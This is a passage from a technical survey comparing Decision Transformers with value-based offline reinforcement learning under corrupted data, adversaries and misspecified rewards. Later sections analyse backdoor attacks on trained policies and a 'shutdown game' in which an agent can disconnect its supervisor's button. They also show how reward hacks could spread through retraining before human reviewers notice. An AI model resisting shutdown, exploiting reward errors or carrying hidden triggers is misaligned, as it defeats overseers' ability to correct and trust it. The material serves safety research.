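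Supervised learning can still outperform value-based methods on some OGBench tasks. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on the original goal-reaching version of the benchmark. In a large maze where the agent is a point, FBC, which is probably behaviour cloning with a flow model, succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 50% for the best value-based method. On the first task in the next environment, FBC succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 87% for a value-based method.

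### Variation, tuning and model selection

Average scores don't show how much results vary between training runs. In Caunhye and Jeewa's tests, the Decision Transformer varied least in seven of eight settings. On Ant's medium-expert data with rewards at every step, its standard deviation was 3.4 points, compared with 21.2 for CQL and 5.8 for IQL. IQL was still the better choice there because its average score was much higher, at 124.2 compared with the Decision Transformer's 90.2. The Decision Transformer also took 7.5 hours to train, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL.

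This stability may not come from the transformer itself. In Omori and colleagues' D4RL tests, filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer had nearly the same average standard deviation, about 6 points. Newer value-based methods can still be unstable. *Generative Value Classifier* reports that two of eight runs of a rival method, BFN, collapsed on one puzzle task.

CQL's results also depend heavily on the implementation. On Hopper's medium dataset, with the whole reward given at the end of the episode, Chen and colleagues report a score of 5.2 for CQL, while Omori and colleagues report 73.9. With a gap this large, it is risky to judge value-based methods in general by one group's CQL scores. Caunhye and Jeewa searched for their own settings, but these gave worse and less consistent results than settings from earlier papers.

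Many published scores also rely on test runs that a purely offline user couldn't make. *Flow Actor-Critic* chose its settings by testing them on one task from each category, then reused them on the others. *Retimed Bellman Flows* reports the score of the best version saved during each run, and copies most of the scores for competing methods from another paper. Sequence models and filtered cloning have the same problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to find the best filter is to run the resulting policies.

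Emmons and colleagues had already found that error on held-out data is a poor substitute for test runs. Park and colleagues' 2024 experiments suggest that this is because the error covers only states like those in the logged data. Tuning is easier when every episode ends in success or failure, because a target return of 1 is then the natural choice for a Decision Transformer, and filtered cloning can keep only the successful trajectories.

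## Corrupted data, noisy observations and adversaries

Most benchmarks use an accurate log and an environment that behaves as it did during recording. A faulty sensor can break both conditions by putting wrong numbers in the log and later giving the finished policy wrong readings. An opponent can also respond to the policy and exploit its weaknesses. A defence against one of these threats may not help with the others.

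### How an error in the log reaches the policy

Suppose a typing error changes the reward for one of the parcel robot's lift deliveries from 8 to 80. In a Decision Transformer's training data, that delivery's return-to-go becomes 80 on the landing, 79 in the corridor and 78 at the desk. The labels on all other deliveries stay correct, so the robot still takes the ramp when a user asks for a return of 8. But if the user asks for the highest return in the log, which is now 78, the model would imitate the lift delivery.

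A value-based method averages over outcomes, so if one lift delivery in ten contains this error, the lift's estimated value is 15.2, above the ramp's 10. The Bellman update then passes this overestimate back to the corridor, the desk and the back door, which also affects trajectories that were recorded correctly. If only one lift delivery in a hundred contains the error, the average is 8.7 and the ramp still looks better.

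A wrong action in the data harms both kinds of method. A Decision Transformer learns to copy it and also uses it as part of the history for later predictions. A value-based method credits it with whatever happened next, and IQL and TD3+BC also imitate it.

When a state is wrong, a Decision Transformer can still use the rest of its context window, whereas a value network usually reads one state at a time. If the recorded next state is wrong, the Bellman target used to train the value network includes the value of a state the agent never reached.

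### Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, altered 30% of the steps in D4RL's medium-replay locomotion datasets, corrupting one kind of entry at a time. They added noise of up to one standard deviation to states and actions, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. They then tested the trained policies in an undisturbed environment. These are the average scores for the three robots:

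| Corrupted entry | Cloning | Decision Transformer | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 51.1 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 20.7 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 51.1 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | 23.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 60.0 |

Value-based methods store each step separately, so a state can be wrong in one record and right in the next. A Decision Transformer stores whole trajectories, where the next state is the following entry, so its two state scores are the same.

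IQL performed better than CQL, which averaged 35.5. Yang, Zhong and colleagues traced this to how IQL trains its policy. When they kept IQL's value learning but trained an actor to maximise the learned values directly, the score fell almost to zero. IQL's weighted cloning limits the damage because a wrong value can only change how strongly the policy imitates a recorded action.

They also prove a bound in which the harm from corruption grows with $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption and $N$ is the dataset size. The harm disappears in large datasets if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. But if 30% of the data is always corrupted, $\zeta$ grows as fast as $N$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data will help.

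IQL did worst with corrupted next states, which produce a few extreme Bellman targets. Robust IQL reduces their influence by replacing the squared error with the *Huber loss*, which grows more slowly for large errors:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta \\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With δ = 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss, while the quadratic formula would add 50. Robust IQL also rescales the states and trains three or five value networks, then uses one of the lower estimates. The networks disagree more about corrupted steps, so those steps get lower values and less weight in the cloning.

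The Decision Transformer scored about twice as high as behaviour cloning and slightly higher than ordinary IQL. With corrupted states it also beat robust IQL, which Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute to its use of history. Nearly all of robust IQL's overall lead comes from the datasets with corrupted actions. Without them, robust IQL averages 55.8 and the Decision Transformer 54.4.

In a harder test, the researchers chose the changes to states and actions that most reduced a trained value network's estimates, and reversed the sign of the corrupted rewards. Robust IQL averaged 56.2, the Decision Transformer 42.7 and IQL 33.1.

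The same paper reports a score of 0.0 for the Decision Transformer on corrupted AntMaze data, compared with 34.5 for robust IQL. This result is weak evidence about the effect of corruption, because Decision Transformers score close to zero in the larger AntMaze tasks even with clean data.

### Robust Decision Transformer

A second group with several of the same members reached a more favourable conclusion about sequence models. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, used small datasets. They kept 10% of the locomotion trajectories, 1% of the Adroit trajectories (50 per task) and all of the kitchen data, then corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards:

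| Corruption | Cloning | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Random, actions | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Random, rewards | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Adversarial, average of all three | 25.5 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

The Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions, and it has three defences:

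1. *Embedding dropout* randomly sets 10% to 20% of the numbers in each token's vector to zero during training, so that the model relies less on any single faulty feature.
2. *Gaussian weighting* gives each training example a weight of $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where δ is the model's prediction error on that example. With β = 1, an example with an error of 0.5 keeps 78% of its weight, and one with an error of 2 keeps only 2%.
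3. *Iterative correction* starts halfway through training. It replaces recorded actions or rewards that differ unusually far from the model's predictions with those predictions, then recalculates the returns-to-go.

Gaussian weighting seemed to contribute most. But the second and third defences both treat surprising entries as likely errors, so they could also discount or overwrite an unusual but correct action.

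The method also benefits from information that a real user might not have, namely which parts of the data are corrupted. Xu and colleagues corrected actions only when they had corrupted the actions, and rewards only when they had corrupted the rewards. They also chose some settings according to the type of corruption, as had been done for robust IQL.

### Why the two studies disagree

Xu and colleagues also ran the locomotion tests on the full datasets, which allows a closer comparison. The averages below cover random corruption of states, actions and rewards, leaving out the earlier study's separate test of next states:

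| Study | Data | Decision Transformer | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhong and colleagues | all | 44.2 | 60.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | all | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10% | 21.2 | 13.7 |

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. Robust IQL trailed the Decision Transformer with less data but caught up on the full datasets. Training time probably matters too, because the earlier study trained robust IQL for 3 million updates and the later one for 1 million. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 1 million may be too few for the full datasets. Their Robust Decision Transformer averaged 53.3 on the full data, but its lead over robust IQL there might disappear with longer training.

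The studies also corrupted states differently. In the later one, a corrupted state also appeared as the next state in the previous step, which makes learning values harder. Actions were corrupted in nominally the same way in both studies, but with the full data the Decision Transformer averaged 20.7 under this corruption in the earlier study and 52.4 in the later one, a difference that remains unexplained.

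Both studies found that the Decision Transformer copes better with corrupted states. Its advantage on small datasets is less consistent. It scored 34.8 to robust IQL's 35.1 with 2% of the medium-quality locomotion data, and 32.3 to 27.6 with 2% of the expert data.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from avoiding bootstrapping. When Xu and colleagues used a transformer for robust IQL's policy, its overall performance improved considerably, especially on Adroit. A longer history window helped in the kitchen tasks, but the return labels mattered more in locomotion, so history doesn't always explain the advantage either.

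More recent work seeks defences that depend less on which family of methods is used. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) changes training to favour network parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters are changed slightly. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the dataset before training, so either family could in principle train on the repaired data.

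### Missing frames and other disturbances

Even a policy trained on clean data may receive bad information when it runs. In *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot with an unreliable connection to its controller. When an observation fails to arrive, the policy receives the previous one again, and its return-to-go stays out of date until a new observation arrives. On expert data, a standard Decision Transformer's performance fell close to zero once more than 67% of the frames were missing.

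DeFog, a version of the Decision Transformer, trains on data with many of the states and returns-to-go hidden. It also receives the number of steps since the last frame arrived. On Walker2d's expert data, its performance barely fell when 80% of the frames were missing, and it matched a standard Decision Transformer when none were. In one demonstration, the HalfCheetah robot ran smoothly for more than 24 steps after receiving only the first frame.

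The model can do this because its input still includes the actions it has taken since the last frame. TD3+BC receives only the current state, and training it with half the frames hidden helped slightly on two robots but made its performance collapse on HalfCheetah. The standard Decision Transformer also receives the history but still failed, so the model must also be trained with missing frames.

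DeFog's training does not protect against corrupted training data. In the random-corruption tests by Xu and colleagues, DeFog averaged 38.1, compared with 45.1 for a standard Decision Transformer. Xu and colleagues suggest that corrupted trajectories contain less redundant information, so hiding whole entries removes too much of what is left. RORL, a value-based method designed for noisy observations at run time, failed in the kitchen and Adroit tasks after training on corrupted data.

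In the same test, the Decision Transformer and robust IQL lost much of their performance as observation noise increased, while the Robust Decision Transformer stayed stable even at the highest noise level. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the locomotion tasks for future work.

Disturbed actions are also a problem for value-based methods. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) tested BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on simulated legged robots. In one setting, IQL's average return fell from 9,316 to 6,198 with random disturbances and to 313 with disturbances chosen to do the most harm. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) reports that further online training under such disturbances made IQL policies much more robust, with a slight loss of normal performance in Hopper.

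Conditions can also change without any fault in the sensors or motors. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) studied traffic control for emergency vehicles and found CQL and IQL more sensitive than a Decision Transformer to changes in traffic demand. This evidence comes from a single simulated application.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent's bad play can inflate recorded returns just as luck can, but a new opponent may deliberately avoid the old one's mistakes.

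Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, illustrate this with a game in which the player chooses one of two actions and the opponent then replies. The best reply holds the player to 0 after the first action and to 1 after the second, but either action can pay 6 if the opponent makes a mistake. Here is a version with illustrative payoffs, in which the recorded players chose at random:

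| Player's action | Payoffs for the opponent's replies | Chance of 6 in the data | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 6 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1 |

With a target return of 6, a Decision Transformer chooses the first action 40% of the time, and a strong opponent then limits its return to 0. ESPER, which replaces recorded returns with averages, does worse in this game because the first action has the higher average. If each action is instead labelled with its worst-case payoff, 0 for the first and 1 for the second, a request for a high return leads to the second action.

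In longer games, the player can respond to the opponent's reply, so the worst-case value has to alternate between the two sides:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \min_{\bar a}\Big[r + \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\bar a$ is the opponent's reply, and $s'$ is the state that follows. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) estimates these values with the asymmetric squared error from IQL, weighted to favour low values for the opponent's choice and high values for the player's. It then trains a Decision Transformer on data relabelled with these estimates. The estimates rely on bootstrapping and cover only replies that occur in the data, so a new opponent could still defeat the policy with a reply that isn't in the data.

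Tang and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of weak and strong Connect Four games, then tested them against opponents that played the best move with different frequencies and otherwise moved at random. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| Opponent's optimal moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
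| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT's advantage over ESPER was largest against the opponent that played optimally 70% of the time. ARDT still lost every game against a perfect opponent, even though it moved first and the first player can always win by playing perfectly. Worst-case labels can also make a policy too cautious. Against an opponent that often moved at random, ARDT did worse when its estimates came closest to the true worst case.

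In simulated robot tasks where an adversary added force to the robot's movements, ARDT had the best worst-case return on five of nine datasets. On Hopper data with few random trajectories, it scored 477.9, compared with 112.1 for the Decision Transformer. ESPER did better than ARDT on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. These experiments compared ARDT only with other return-conditioned methods, so they don't show whether a value-based method would handle opponents better.

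ARDT's tests also left out chance events such as dice rolls. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* extends the approach to games with both chance and an opponent. Its method, CART, averages over chance events when calculating the value of each stage of the game, and the paper reports better worst-case returns in several such games.

### Poisoned datasets and models

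An attacker who can tamper with a dataset may want the policy to behave normally in tests and misbehave only in particular situations. *BAFFLE* (2022) showed that a poisoned dataset can implant such behaviour in agents trained by offline reinforcement learning. The attack targets the data rather than a particular algorithm, so switching algorithms is not a reliable defence.

Sequence models can carry hidden behaviour too. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) implanted it in Decision Transformers and two related models by altering them after training, so checking the original dataset would not reveal it. They also found that manipulating rewards, a common attack on methods based on the Bellman update, made little difference, because these models learn to reproduce actions instead of maximising rewards.

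False rewards can still do harm in a simpler way, by giving bad behaviour a high return. In the original Decision Transformer paper, Chen and colleagues warned that malicious parties could design rewards to produce unintended behaviour. Suppose someone adds 20 points to every logged trip that left a parcel in the wrong room. The recorded actions are all genuine, but a robot trained on these logs will imitate those trips when a user asks for a high return.

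## Misspecified rewards and harmful actions that are rare in the data

A reward can mislead a policy without any tampering if the person who wrote it left something out. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention an agent that got a high score in a racing game without finishing the course. Its designers had given it a *misspecified reward*, one that differs from what they wanted.

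Suppose vases line the parcel robot's corridor, and the reward formula doesn't mention them. The robot could save a step by taking a tighter line and knocking one over. No operator ever did this, because they knew that nobody wants broken vases. Sam Marks uses a similar example in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* to argue that records of human behaviour contain values that the reward leaves out. A method that only maximised the reward would break the vases. A return-conditioned policy should leave them alone, even though breaking them would raise its return, because it weights each action by how often the operators took it.

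### The shutdown game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* applies this argument to an agent that could resist its supervisor. (A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) The agent plays an Atari game for points. A supervisor has a shutdown button that stops the agent and cuts its reward to 0. The supervisor presses the button in 1% of games, but the agent can disconnect it at any time without penalty.

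Suppose that 1% of the recorded agents disconnected the button, and that an agent always succeeds unless the supervisor shuts it down. Conditioning on success then gives:

| Action | Recorded agents | Chance of success | Product | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the button | 1% | 100% | 0.0100 | 1.01% |
| Leave it connected | 99% | 99% | 0.9801 | 98.99% |

A method that maximised exact values would compare 100% with 99% and disconnect the button every time.

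The return-conditioned policy leaves the button alone because disconnecting it barely improves the chance of success, as Russo's result on success conditioning predicts. The drawback of this protection is that the policy would be just as slow to adopt a harmless shortcut that raised its chance of success by 1%.

According to the post, the argument would probably fail if the supervisor needed two successive actions to shut the agent down. The formula suggests why. Suppose the first action is a visible warning, the second follows 99% of the time, and 1% of the recorded agents who got the warning disconnected the button. Disconnecting it raises the chance of success from 1% to 100%. Multiplying each choice's frequency in the data by its chance of success gives 0.01 for disconnecting the button and 0.0099 for leaving it connected, so the policy disconnects it about half the time, even though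 only 1% of the warned agents in the data did.

A real network also has to learn very small probabilities accurately. If agents disconnect the button in one game out of 100, and a game has 1,000 steps, the chance per step is about 0.001%. A network that learned 0.1% instead would disconnect the button in 63% of games. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to lower the *temperature*, a sampling setting, so that the network picks unlikely actions less often. Halving it squares the odds between two actions, which would cut the 63% to about 0.1%.

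### How strongly to favour a high return

Marks describes three ways to choose the target return:

1. A *satisficer* asks for a fixed return that the user would be happy with.
2. A *quantiliser* asks for a return in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far.
3. *Exponential weighting* draws a return $R$ at random, with probability proportional to how common it is in the data times $e^{R/\beta}$.

Filtered behaviour cloning is also a form of quantiliser, and the multi-game Decision Transformer chose its targets by a version of exponential weighting.

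The choice matters when a harmful trick pays well. Suppose one recorded episode in 10,000 contains a trick that earns 10 points more than usual, while the other returns are nearly equal. With a perfectly trained model, the trick would appear this often:

| Method | Episodes with the trick |
|---|---|
| Satisficer with an ordinary target | 0% |
| Quantiliser, top 5% | 0.2% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | 69% |
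| Exact maximisation | 100% |

A quantiliser that uses the top 5% can make a behaviour at most 20 times as common as it was in the data, however high its reward. Exponential weighting has no such limit unless the reward is bounded. Marks prefers quantilisers and is more nervous about exponential weighting, which behaves much more like an optimiser.

The same weighting appeared in Kumar, Peng and Levine's derivation of reward-conditioned policies, because it is the exact solution to a form of reward maximisation. Let $\pi_0$ be the model without any conditioning, and suppose a developer trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

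$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_0$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

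$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. A Decision Transformer can sample from $\pi^*$ by drawing a return with exponential weighting and then conditioning on it.

The equivalence assumes that nothing in the trajectory depends on luck, as when a language model writes a single answer.

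### Conditioning compared with human feedback training

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on human ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a KL penalty. They could instead put each text's rating before it, train a model to predict the rated texts, and prompt that model with a high rating.

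In the ideal case, the equivalence makes RLHF a form of exponential weighting. But with a weak penalty, RLHF pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, while conditioning is still meant to reproduce the whole range of answers that people rated highly. Conditioning therefore suits a user who wants several different suggestions. A user can also ask for a rating that good human answers often get, which puts less pressure on the model to exploit the raters' biases than searching for the maximum would. However, predicting a whole range of answers is harder, so the answers may be worse.

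Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Interactions with other approaches* that models trained with reinforcement learning often show *mode collapse*, settling on one successful kind of answer and no longer producing others. Under the equivalence, this shouldn't happen, so real training evidently doesn't reach the ideal policy. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the original model but did not improve the answers by the true measure.

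### Targets that require the harmful action

The argument from rarity fails when the target return can't be reached without the harmful action. If every recorded game above 1,000 points came from an agent that had disconnected the button, a policy with a target above 1,000 would always disconnect it, even though only 1% of agents did so.

A target can have almost the same effect without being impossible. In one variation discussed for the shutdown game, the supervisor may press the button at any step. If there is a 1% chance of a press at each step, an agent that leaves the button connected has about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. Conditioning on a score that takes 1,000 steps to earn would then make the policy disconnect the button 99.6% of the time.

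The formula gives no answer for targets above every recorded return, and the discussion of the shutdown game ends in disagreement about how a network would generalise to them. A capable enough model might work out from the data that only an agent with a disconnected button could score so highly.

Hubinger and colleagues see this as a reason for both hope and concern about Decision Transformers. A careful user can ask for exactly the level of performance that the model can safely deliver, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow. But they consider Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the user is careless, because it is easy to ask for far more than the model can safely deliver.

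The argument also does not cover harmful actions that are common in the data. If 99% of recorded agents press a useless button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, the table for the shutdown game applies with the labels changed, and the policy presses the button 98.99% of the time. A value-based method with a correct reward would learn not to press it.

### Retraining on the model's own successes

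In the shutdown game, the rate of disconnection stays near 1% only because the data never change. Suppose the developers let the policy play, train a new policy on its successful games, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the rate grows as follows:

| Rounds | Games in which the policy disconnects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
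| 457 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

If the supervisor pressed the button in 10% of games instead of 1%, even odds would take only about 44 rounds.

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) describes a method that retrains in a similar way. After offline training, it fills a buffer with the highest-return trajectories from the dataset. The model then plays a whole episode with a high target return, and the program relabels the episode with the return it achieved. Each new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer, so one round in the table corresponds roughly to replacing the whole buffer. The buffer keeps failures as well as successes, but conditioning on a high return still favours the actions that led to success. The method also keeps the policy's randomness above a minimum so that it explores, which could make rare actions more common than they were in the data.

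A harmful trick can spread much faster if it earns far more reward than anything else. Marks considers a quantiliser that aims for the top 5% of the last 10,000 episodes, one of which contains such a trick. A critic in the discussion argues that a large model could learn from that single episode that much higher rewards are possible, and change its behaviour at once. Marks replies that an Online Decision Transformer is trained to match past episodes, not to seek reward, so a policy that always used the trick would poorly match the other 499 episodes in the top 500.

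Marks's reply is convincing about the first update, but the policy would still change quickly. The new policy would use the trick in 1 episode out of 500, or 20 of the next 10,000. All 20 would be in the top 500, so the following policy would use it 4% of the time, the next 80%, and the one after that always. Human reviewers would have two or three batches to notice the problem and give the trick a low score.

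Marks also suggests keeping human episodes as half of the training data. If the target still came from the top 5% of the mixture, the rates would be 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%, so they would rise almost as quickly. Choosing a target return from the human episodes alone would exclude a trick that earns more than any of them, but it would also limit how much the policy could improve.

There is also pressure to replace this kind of retraining with reward maximisation. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) reports that the Online Decision Transformer performs poorly when its offline data have low rewards, and that adding the value-based training signal from TD3 helps. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) trains a Decision Transformer online with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning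 algorithm, and a value network. Marks expects maximising reward this way would improve performance but probably destroy the safety advantage.

### When a high score is mostly error

Asking for a higher return can select for errors in the reward, even without retraining. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa write the measured score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. They study the average true value among outcomes that score at least $t$.

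Suppose a record's true value $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score usually equals $V$, but one record in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. Records that score at least 2 have an average true value of about 2.3, because most of them have no error. Only about one record in 3.5 million has a true value of 5 or more, so nearly every record that scores above 5 does so because of the error. Raising the target from 2 to 5 therefore lowers the average true value to about 0, the same as with no selection.

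The general result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A *heavy-tailed* distribution is one whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, selecting for a high score is no better than choosing at random. If extreme errors instead become rare faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit as $t$ rises.

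Staying close to the original policy doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the original policy, without achieving any more of what the designers want. For example, a policy can raise its average score by 10 by producing an outcome that scores 10,000 in one episode out of 1,000. As these outcomes become rarer and their scores more extreme, the KL distance shrinks towards zero.

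They also tested two reward models for language. For one, they sampled 16,000 texts written by a chat model and found that the scores were roughly normal, and so had light tails. A search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores. Using the best result in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03 but would move the policy far from the original in KL divergence. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, though the tests measured only the scores.

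Both theorems about selection assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. A review of Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiling faces, which usually indicate happy people but would not in a world full of artificial faces. A return-conditioned policy would be unlikely to create such a world if the data contained nothing like it, so errors of this kind matter most when the user asks for a return beyond the recorded range.

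### What the model is predicting

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a broader case for conditioned predictors, mainly language models. Their argument concerns *inner alignment*, the problem of making sure that a trained model pursues its training objective instead of another goal that happened to work during training. They believe this is easier for prediction than for any other objective that they know of, because prediction is so simple. They conclude that conditioning a predictor is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

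This is a judgement, not an experimental result. Marks is more cautious and notes that a model trained to predict could still have its own goals and behave well only during training.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe serious risks. One is that a user can condition only on what is recorded in the data, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the parcel robot is rewarded when a scanner reads the parcel's label. A user who requests a high return is then requesting only a successful scan. If some operators scanned parcels and left them in the corridor, the model may do the same.

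The model may also predict the wrong kind of author. If a user asks a language model for work better than any human has produced, the most likely author might be an AI system, possibly one with harmful aims. Training a model on its own outputs makes this more likely. The same reward can also fit several kinds of author, so high marks for helpfulness could lead a model to predict either a helpful assistant or one that only pretends to be helpful.

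### Pessimism and wrong rewards

The comparison with an exact maximiser is unfair to offline value-based methods, because pessimism also keeps them close to the data. Suppose such a method plays the shutdown game and subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that appears $n$ times:

| Recorded games | Disconnect | Leave connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 |
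| 10 million | 1.00 − 0.003 = 0.997 | 0.99 − 0.0003 = 0.990 |

With 10,000 games, this method always leaves the button connected, which is safer than the return-conditioned policy. With 10 million, it always disconnects the button, because the penalty shrinks as the evidence grows. The return-conditioned policy disconnects the button 1.01% of the time, however large the dataset is.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that pessimism can produce good behaviour even from a completely wrong reward. In one example, an agent in a grid has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded episodes end early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method assigns low values to anything outside the data, so it favours paths that can continue for a long time within the data. These paths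 lead to the key whether the reward is zero, random or reversed.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, while staying within the behaviour covered by the data. The learned policy does well on the true reward only if the data have a helpful bias, such as longer recordings for better behaviour.

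They trained about 16,000 agents to test this. The table gives some of their scores for three value-based methods and a Decision Transformer. ATAC is a method with provable pessimism, and "reversed" means that training used the negative of the true reward:

| Dataset | Reward | ATAC | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | true | 84.8 | 57.4 | 85.0 | 62.4 |
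| | reversed | 91.5 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 62.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | true | 101.5 | 61.0 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| | reversed | 48.1 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 68.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | true | 91.5 | 94.8 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| | reversed | 41.0 | 37.9 | 42.4 | 78.3 |

Reversing the reward did no harm on Hopper's medium data, where robots that stay upright produce longer recordings and higher returns. But it sharply lowered the value-based methods' scores on the other two datasets.

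In the tests with wrong rewards, however, IQL and CQL collapsed on Hopper's medium-replay data because Li and colleagues had removed the steps in which the robot falls. Without those steps, IQL scored 6.1 and CQL 4.4 even with the true reward. HalfCheetah gives a cleaner comparison because its episodes never end early.

The Decision Transformer probably looks so robust to a wrong reward on HalfCheetah because its target return has little effect on its behaviour. Li and colleagues set the target from the top 10% of returns, as measured by the reward used in training. When that reward was reversed, those returns came from the worst trajectories, so a model whose behaviour matched its target should have scored about as badly as the weaker half of the data. The Decision Transformer scored 78.3, which suggests that the target made little difference, as with other Decision Transformers on this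 robot. A model that matched its target more closely would probably be more sensitive to a wrong reward.

The survival instinct can also be harmful. If the log of a game stops when the supervisor presses the shutdown button, a pessimistic method could treat the shutdown like the lava and learn to avoid it, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues warn that it can also preserve social biases in the data, and that changing the reward would not easily correct them.

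When people can label the harm, they can remove it from the data. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from 16 datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of them. The best earlier safe-learning method for each task, which used all the data, did so on 7. But ATAC far exceeded the limit on all four tasks in which a robot has to run in circles.

### Conditional training of language models

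Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested conditioning with text data in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small language models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens of text. For one task, an automatic classifier scored every sentence for offensive content, and a program put a "good" or "bad" marker before it based on the score. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. They call this *conditional training* and note its resemblance to the Decision Transformer.

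The average offensiveness score of the generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues also tried to reduce leaks of personal information and violations of a programming style guide. They compared conditional training with filtering out bad text and with two methods that weight the training text by reward. One of these two methods uses a learned value function, as IQL does. Only conditional training was among the best compromises between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering led to fewer style violations.

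These results show that a model can learn from bad examples without imitating them. They are weaker evidence about misspecified rewards, because the classifier that labelled the training text also scored the output. If the classifier missed some kind of offensive sentence, the labels and the results would be wrong in the same way. The experiment also differs from the shutdown game, where the harmful action has no label and the policy avoids it only because it is rare in the data.

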